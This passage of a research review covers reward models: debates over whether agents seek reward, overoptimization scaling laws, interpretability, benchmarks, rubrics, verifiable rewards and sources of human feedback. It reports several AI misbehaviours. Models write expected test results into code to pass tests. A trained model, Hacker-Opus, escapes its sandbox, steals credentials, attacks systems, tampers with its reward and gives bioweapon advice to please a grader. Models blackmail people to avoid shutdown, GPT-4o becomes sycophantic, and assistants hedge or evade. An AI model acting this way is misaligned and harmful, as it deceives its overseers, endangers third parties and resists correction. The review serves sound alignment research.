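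If Turner is right, a reward model is a tool for shaping an agent, not a description of the agent's goals. Leike and colleagues' reward-result gap concerns agents that have not learned to earn full reward, but Turner's point also applies to agents that have. They may be pursuing something that merely coincided with the reward, and inspecting the reward model would not reveal it. He advises developers to ask which habits of thought each reward will strengthen instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize.

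Christiano, replying under the essay, agreed that trained policies probably don't optimize anything in a pure sense, but he thought training would still push them toward seeking reward. Unless reward and task completion coincide perfectly in practice, an agent that understands its situation can get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training would favor the reward-seeker over time. The two seldom coincide perfectly when a learned model supplies the reward, since every error in the model is an opportunity to get more reward by departing from the task. The accuracy of the reward model therefore affects what the policy learns to pursue, though it doesn't fully determine it.

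By 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into the code. Many readers took this as evidence against Turner. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he answered that such models were finding unintended ways to pass a test, which is different from valuing the reward signal itself. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

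Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had assumed that an agent would learn about the world before it learned about reward, so reward could not become its main goal early on. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably tampers with its reward and would rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. By "reliably" he means more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks.

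An experiment at Anthropic has since produced something much closer to such a system. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible proxy for what a real training run might produce without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking.

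Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, and its misbehavior then spread much further. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building bioweapons. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to score highly. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorized attack in the same simulations.

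This behavior supports Christiano's expectation that exploitable rewards will produce reward-seeking. But it doesn't fit the simplest picture of a reward maximizer, because Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader or where misbehavior would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues also found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself. Whether it would meet Turner's threshold depends on how often it would give up the task itself for reward, not on whether it will break rules to get a high score.

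The experiment partly supports both sides of the argument. Someone who read the 80 reward functions could have found many loopholes, and closing them might have prevented the damage. But a list of loopholes would not have shown that a policy trained on them would attack outside systems. Ordinary tests of the policy's behavior would not have shown this clearly either, and Qi and colleagues think detecting such models will require new methods, such as studying their internal workings.

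### Looking inside reward models

A separate reward model would still be valuable if people could find its faults more easily than a policy's. Its output is simpler, because it gives each answer a single number, while a policy can write many pages. But developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts words with one that produces a score. The layers below it are about as hard to interpret as a policy's.

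*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) is one attempt to change the design. It describes the internal activity behind an ordinary reward score as opaque and inserts a sparse autoencoder before the score. This network rewrites the activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, each meant to correspond to one recognizable concept. The reward model computes its score from the strengths of these features, so an inspector can see which of them raised or lowered it. The model trains on ordinary comparisons and needs no separate ratings for qualities such as politeness or accuracy. However, the inspector still has to work out what each feature represents. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to study policies, so the technique does not give reward models a unique advantage.

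Another approach tests the scores exhaustively without examining the internal workings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had each of ten openly available reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every possible one-token answer to a prompt (a token is a word or part of a word). This ranks all the answers from best to worst, including ones no human tester would have thought to try.

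The method becomes impractical for longer answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 one-token answers but 10 billion two-token answers, so the method can't find flaws that appear only in long arguments. A policy can also be used to rank all one-token answers, since it computes a probability for every possible next token at once. The reward model's ranking is easier to interpret, because a policy's probabilities also reflect how common each word is.

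*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used this exhaustive ranking to find a fault that would be hard to see in the training comparisons. Reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, rewarded different values from those built on Google's Gemma. The study traced these differences to the probabilities that the original language models gave to words before they were trained as reward models. It turned the differences in probability into implicit reward scores, which showed the same biases. New reward models also inherited the biases of their base models, even when the source and amount of comparison data were the same.

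The finding shows that inspecting reward models can uncover problems. It also weakens the case for treating a reward model as an independent check on the policy. Developers often build the two from the same language model, so a bias in that model can affect both the policy's answers and the scores meant to correct them.

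## How accurate a reward model must be before an agent can optimize it

The first assumption requires "sufficiently high accuracy" but doesn't specify a threshold. One is hard to set because training the agent changes what the reward model has to evaluate, so researchers have instead studied accuracy by optimizing against an imperfect reward model and recording when the behavior stops improving.

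### How the true score rises and falls

Running this experiment with people would take a very large number of judgments, because every point on the curve needs its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. Its scores defined how good an answer was. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimized against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true score of the results.

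They optimized using either reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n does not train the policy further, but it changes the distribution of answers, so its output has a KL divergence from the original policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the original policy's average score at zero. The true score then followed these curves:

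best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. Both depend on the reward model, and they differ between the two methods. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | True score |
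|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The score peaks at d = a/(2b), here 2.5, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve is flat near the peak. Going from 147 samples to 1,400 raises the score by only 0.05, and going on to 22,000 lowers it by the same amount. Someone using this reward model to pick from a few dozen answers would stay below the peak, where more optimization still raises the score.

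Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the outcome of an experiment with up to 60,000 samples. That is good evidence for the shape of the curve in that range, but the values at the far end of the table are extrapolated.

The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4) and reaches zero at d = 7.4 (a KL divergence of about 55). In the experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same deterioration. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for the other.

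The small reward models' scores kept rising while the true score fell, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

The true score can fall only if its link to the reward model's score weakens as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Picking high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true score still rises whenever the reward model's score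 does.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimized further before the score peaked. In reinforcement learning, the value of a stayed about the same as reward models grew, while b shrank. The peak is very sensitive to b. In the example above, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79.

Increasing the number of comparisons beyond about 2,000 also raised the true score and reduced its decline under optimization. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size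 and the amount of training data.

Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy mattered less than they had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring if more capable policies are feared to exploit a reward model faster. But they tested only two sizes, and they caution that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that their curves might not hold for policies that can. Hacker-Opus, the Claude model that learned to pursue high scores by almost any means, is some evidence that such policies now exist.

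In these experiments, the usual KL penalty worked like early stopping. It controlled how far training went but did not change the true score policies reached at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their training settings.

Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score is higher than with a single round by b × d × ln k, assuming that a and b stay constant between rounds. The second round adds 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 × b × d and the fourth 0.29 × b × d. This pattern is consistent with later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, in which the gains from repeated rounds shrank after the third.

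Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarize forum posts with DPO and two related methods, at seven KL penalty strengths. For all three methods, summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point, and the curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With weak penalties, the policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

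Here the size of the policy did matter. The model with 1 billion parameters began to deteriorate almost at once, while the one with 6.9 billion held up much better. The two findings are compatible because a policy trained with DPO is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true score grows roughly in proportion to

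√min(ln M, K).

The derivation treats the true scores of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When m is large, the highest of m draws averages about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of 2M draws. A policy within a KL divergence of K also cannot gain more than σ√(2K), so the lower of these two limits applies.

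K should therefore grow with ln M. A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a looser one lets the policy exploit errors without any further gain. Only comparisons relevant to the prompt count toward M. InstructGPT's 50,000 or so comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 10.8 if all of them were relevant to every prompt, but only about 6.2 if one in a hundred were. Nobody knows the right fraction for a real model, so developers cannot yet use the formula to set K directly.

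The formula also implies that improving accuracy with data alone takes an extremely large number of comparisons. Doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, which would increase 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak true score, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger reward models. These results are strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns and somewhat weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, without training a policy or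 using human judgments.

### Why accuracy on a test is a weak guide

A user cares about regret, the difference between the true score of the best available policy and that of the policy training produces. The natural way to check a reward model, however, is to count how often it picks the better of two answers in a held-out test. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

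A reward model can be accurate on nearly all comparisons and still fail under optimization if it badly overrates one rare answer. Suppose a policy gives a worthless answer once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores that answer at 10. It scores all other answers correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a test on random pairs of the policy's answers, the worthless one appears in about 0.2 percent of pairs, so the reward model is 99.8 percent accurate. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 nevertheless selects the worthless answer 63 percent of the time, because it appears at least once in that share of samples and always has the highest score. The KL-penalized objective favors it even more. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward and then normalizes, which raises the worthless answer's share from 0.1 percent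 to about 93 percent.

That calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies what happens before then, for methods that adjust a policy directly. In these methods, an answer gains probability at a rate that depends on how likely it already is and how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average. An error on a very unlikely answer therefore has almost no effect for a long time, which the paper proves for a simplified policy with a single prompt. But the longer the training, the rarer an answer has to be for the error to stay harmless, and the required rarity grows exponentially. In a training run that samples 100,000 answers to similar prompts, a one-in-a-thousand answer would appear about a hundred times, while a one-in-a-billion answer would probably never appear.

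Errors on likely answers can be harmless too. If the reward model scores a bad answer too high but below the policy's average, training still makes that answer less likely.

Some reward errors help training, even though an accuracy test would count them as mistakes. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. The mediocre answer was much more likely at the start. When they trained the policy on the true rewards, it quickly put nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer and then stalled, because the best answer had become too rare to influence training much. When they wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

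The opposite error is giving a middling reward to a bad answer that the agent is likely to produce. This can stall training in the same way, even when the reward is too low for the agent to end up preferring that answer.

Shang and colleagues used this theory to design a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the inferior answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models each, and judged quality with another reward model. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would improve a policy most, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to unlikely answers, which the theory also supports, did not reliably help.

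In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, the accuracy of a DPO policy's implicit reward model also had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such benchmark and tests how well its scores predict results in use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70 percent of the prompts came from real conversations with AI models and had not been published before. In most areas the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

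Questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, test whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores.

Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The highest score Malik and colleagues reported was 77.2, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model acting as a judge. The hardest area was precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where none of the leading conventional reward models got more than 45 percent right.

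Scores have risen since. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for a language model that follows a written evaluation procedure and looks up criteria or runs checks as needed. With extra material for individual questions, such as specific constraints, it reached 86.0. The same language model scored 81.1 without the procedure and 77.7 with the general material pasted into its prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes training such models on 26 million comparisons that language models selected under human guidance.

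Whether a higher benchmark score helps depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with their average results on these tests.

The results were different for reinforcement learning, in which a policy was trained against each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models led to poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies.

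The main exception arose when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. The trained policy was then much worse, even if the reward model had one of the highest scores. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used to train the policy also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading that reward model. However, a reward model built from the same starting model as the policy is likely to share the policy's biases, which makes it a less independent check.

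The amount of optimization probably explains much of the contrast between the two uses. Picking the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, so the reward model still scores the policy's ordinary answers, which resemble those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, to answers that no fixed benchmark contains.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

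In the experiments with gold models, overoptimization eventually shows up as a drop in the true score. But Luo and colleagues describe a failure that grows while success is still rising.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has carried out its instruction. Robometer looked accurate, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. During training, the robot's success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, from 14 to 25 percent. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by about 14 points and wrong-drawer failures stayed almost unchanged.

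Robometer's accuracy was misleading because most failures were easy to recognize. In a typical failure, the robot achieved very little and got a low score. When Robometer compared a success with a wrong-drawer failure, it scored the success higher 54 percent of the time, barely above chance.

The formula for the best KL-penalized policy explains why both outcomes grew. It multiplies each attempt's probability by exp(reward/β), so any kind of outcome, good or bad, that scores above average becomes more common at first. The following table applies the formula to the average rewards, with β set to 0.5 to give an overall shift of realistic size.

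| Outcome | Share before | Average reward | Multiplier | Calculated share | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% | 27% |
| Only upper drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% | 48% |

Robometer correctly scored successful attempts slightly above wrong-drawer attempts, but this did not prevent the damage, because both scored far above the ordinary failures they replaced. Under much stronger optimization, an outcome's highest scores matter more than its average. In some of the other training runs, wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores, so they came to dominate and success fell, as in the familiar curve.

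The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The robot went to the wrong drawer in 8 percent of attempts before training, 10 percent after training on task completion, and 24 percent after training on Robometer. The last two figures each come from 120 trials.

The explanation depends only on what the policy does before training, so the developer can test it in advance. The developer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, sorts the outcomes, and compares the average reward for a given failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training should make it more common. Luo and colleagues applied this check in nine studies, seven of them before training, and it was right each time. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The rate of that error rose from 20 to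 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object not named in the instruction back where it started, re-rendered the images, and had Robometer score the new ones. In these images, a robot that had stacked the wrong cube appeared to have done nothing. In the arrangement where the problem had been worst, training on these scores eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 percent.

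The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and is more informative than overall accuracy. But someone has to think of a failure before they can test for it. The wrong drawer is an obvious candidate, but a policy that writes long answers or acts in an open environment can fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### What disagreement between labelers limits

Disagreement among people also limits how accurately a reward model can predict human judgments. Leike reported that OpenAI's paid raters agreed with one another 70 to 80 percent of the time, so no model could match all of their individual judgments.

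The rate at which raters agree does not by itself determine the exact ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. Suppose two raters agree on 75 percent of pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, and each rater independently makes the more popular choice with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.75 when q is about 0.85, so a reward model that always predicted the popular choice would match about 85 percent of individual judgments. Raters would also agree on 75 percent of pairs if everyone agreed on half of them and chose at random on the other half, but then the best possible model would match only 75 percent of judgments. Other mixes of easy and hard pairs give ceilings between these two. A reward model that scores 75 percent on such data might therefore be as accurate as possible or have up to ten points left to gain.

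RewardBench 2 largely avoids this problem by using answers that are correct or incorrect by a fairly objective standard, so scores on it can go higher.

A reward model can keep learning from noisy labels even when the noise limits its test score. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. Even a perfect reward model would have matched only 66.4 percent of these labels, and two labelers this unreliable would agree on at most 66 percent of pairs, less than OpenAI's raters did. More comparisons still improved the results along nearly the same curve, because random errors cancel out.

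Errors that labelers share do not cancel out, and experiments with gold models cannot detect them, because the gold model's judgments are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. When raters reward an answer that merely looks right, the gap between their labels and what people want adds to the gap that the experiments measure. Real training may therefore go wrong earlier than the experimental curves suggest. Raters can also disagree because they want different things, and then no single score is accurate for all of them.

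### Enough accuracy for a given amount of optimization

These results suggest a testable reading of "sufficiently high accuracy". A reward model is accurate enough for a particular starting policy, training method and amount of optimization if, when training stops, behavior is better on average than before and no serious failure has been growing despite that improvement. The same model can be accurate enough for choosing among 16 answers but not for a long run of reinforcement learning. To test this, the developer needs to judge the trained policy's behavior independently of the reward model, because the model's score rises whether or not the behavior improves.

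On this reading, a reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, provided that it stays accurate on answers like those the current policy produces. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to achieve this without new human labels. They give the reward model the policy's internal activity as an additional input and retrain a small part of the model after every step. Compared with a fixed reward model, this raised the policy's win rate by 5 to 8 points on a test of general conversation and by about 6 points in summarization. The retraining uses the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers as examples of good and bad. This can help the model keep up with a changing policy, but it would also reinforce an answer that the model badly overrates, and correcting that error requires a judgment from outside the model.

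The 2018 proposal needs more than this, because it is meant to keep working for agents more capable than people. The curves describe average quality over many answers, and an agent at the top of its curve could still do something irreversible once in a million attempts. The first assumption has good support for moderate optimization with regular outside checks. But none of these experiments establishes how accurate the reward model would have to be for an agent that optimizes very hard in situations where even one failure is unacceptable.

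## Who supplies the feedback now

In the 2018 design, the user wants the work done, decides what counts as good work, and judges samples of it while the agent trains. Developers of language models have since divided these roles among customers, paid labelers, company staff, other models and computer programs. The practical meaning of the first assumption therefore depends on whose judgments the reward model learns from.

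### Paid labelers

The division between users and judges was already clear in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adopted the 2018 paper's aim of making models act as the user intends. The users were mostly customers who had typed requests into OpenAI's test page for earlier versions of the model, but about 40 contractors did the judging.

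The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Each ranking contained between 6 pairs (for four answers) and 36 (for nine), so the reward model learned from at least 199,000 pairwise comparisons. (Leike's figure of about 50,000 probably counts rankings, including those the team held back for validation.) The team then trained the policy against the finished reward model, with a KL penalty to limit overoptimization. They could repeat the cycle with answers from the newest policy, but most of the comparisons covered answers from models trained only to imitate the contractors.

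The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 also received a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* adds that training took only about 300,000 episodes, few enough for people to have labeled every one by hand. At that scale, saving human effort was a weaker reason to use a reward model than it had been in Atari.

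These results show that the policy learned what the contractors liked. Reward models also predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not trained on, with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose data they had. But a contractor saw only the prompt, and had to guess what the customer meant and what the answer was for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could be wrong, but do not report how often it was.

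The researchers' own preferences also entered through the labeling instructions. They told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT learned to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused this hedging. In the 2018 design, the person who asked the question could have marked that answer down. The researchers describe InstructGPT as aligned to a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and do not claim that this group is the right one.

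### Written principles

Nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and say what goal they represent, and a developer who changes the goal has to collect new labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a two-stage method that replaced human labels for harmlessness with about ten principles written in plain English.

In the first stage, a model that already followed instructions answered harmful requests, criticized its answers against a principle, and rewrote them. Training on the rewritten answers produced a less harmful model. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fit a principle. These choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeded as before.

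Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favored the AI judge. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, so the older assistants often refused to engage with controversial questions. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a clearer statement of the goal, and human labels collected under the new instruction might have worked as well.

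For harmlessness, the reward model now learned how one language model interpreted a few written principles the developer had chosen. This made learning easier, because the language model was already good at recognizing what counts as harmful, and it let outsiders read and dispute the principles. But if the language model misread a principle, the same error could affect thousands of labels. Users had no part in this except through the helpfulness labels, which came from crowdworkers.

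### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a reference answer to a medical or scientific question and writes 7 to 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, a judge model grades the policy's answers against these criteria.

In a common version, the judge decides whether each criterion is met, and the reward is the weight of the desirable criteria met plus the weight of the pitfalls avoided, divided by the total weight. Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for explaining that the dose depends on body weight, 2 for recommending fluids, and 5 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that omits only the explanation about dose earns 12 of 15 points, a reward of 0.8. A blank answer earns 5 points,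 a reward of 0.33, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable such rewards remain during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three more capable models check the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

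The rubrics themselves had a second problem, which the strong judge didn't fix. Models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, but models comparing the same answers without a rubric preferred the policy from before training. After training, answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and the gains in rubric score came mostly from criteria that reward an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this encouraged long answers with many claims, some of them false.

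*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that trains on the verdicts of several judge models at once. This may reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but it can't add a criterion that is missing from their shared rubric. Rubrics bring back a difficulty that led Leike and colleagues to reward modeling. A person or model has to write down what makes an answer good, and anything omitted from the rubric isn't rewarded.

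### Programs that check the answer

When an answer is either right or wrong, training may not need a judge. A program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. This is called a verifiable reward, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

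DeepSeek's researchers gave two reasons for not using a learned reward model on reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. Retraining the reward model during training was the 2018 proposal's main remedy for reward hacking, but DeepSeek judged it not worth the extra computing and complexity when a program could do the checking.

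Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues made the same choice for a coding model from the software company JetBrains, described in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (2026). They write that a program could unambiguously check the answers to every training prompt, so they never had to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". But the system that computed rewards also included a language model for grading free-form answers.

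Kojic and colleagues wanted one version of Mellum 2 to answer briefly, but in an early run it began to write out long reasoning full of words such as "wait". They added a rule that reduced the reward for correct answers containing such words. Near the end of training, math answers contained an average of 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the rule. But the share of harmful responses in a safety test rose from 8.4 to 23.1 percent over the reinforcement learning stage. That stage covered six kinds of task, including code, mathematics and tool use, and none was about refusing harmful requests. This may explain the rise, although they did not isolate its cause.

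Policies also exploit programmed checks, for instance by writing a test's expected results into the code. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases".

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately built an extreme case. Their program rewarded answers to yes-or-no legal questions for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether they were right. The reward climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 percent. Most of the fall occurred because the program kept rewarding length beyond the 256 tokens the model could write, so answers usually ran out of space before the final line, which was meant to contain the "yes" or "no".

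DeepSeek's argument is therefore strongest for tasks like competition mathematics, where a correct final answer is hard to fake. Software tests cover only some of what a programmer wants, and a count of legal phrases covers almost none of what a client wants. Where developers can write the goal as a program, they don't need the first assumption, so the success of verifiable rewards isn't evidence for or against it.

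### Where learned reward models remain

DeepSeek itself went back to learned reward models for everything else. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, and its training had done little for writing or general questions. For R1, the finished product, the company trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each of 66,000 pairs of answers four times, and the helpfulness model learned from those comparisons. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because its researchers found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

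*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. The combination gave better results than either type of reward alone.

Leike's essay is evidence that Anthropic still used reward modeling in some form. In tests, several models from early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's response included example behavior to imitate, new prompts for reinforcement learning, and "synthetic reward modeling data", artificially generated examples for training a reward model. Leike reports that such misbehavior fell to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. He doesn't separate the effects of the three measures, so the result can't be credited to the reward model alone. He also writes that Anthropic had made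 little progress on hard tasks with fuzzy goals, despite working on them for much of 2025.

Researchers are also still trying to get more out of scarce human judgments. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, a model can choose correctly after writing a bad critique, and training then reinforces both. The dataset has 12,000 comparisons with critiques written by people and 48,000 with only the preferred answer marked. A second model learns from the human critiques which points a good critique should cover, then grades critiques across the whole dataset. This improved accuracy on seven benchmarks. People still set the standard for critiques, but they wrote them for only a fifth of the data, and before training begins on the policy that will use the reward model.

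### Thumbs-up from ChatGPT users

Real users still contribute to training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

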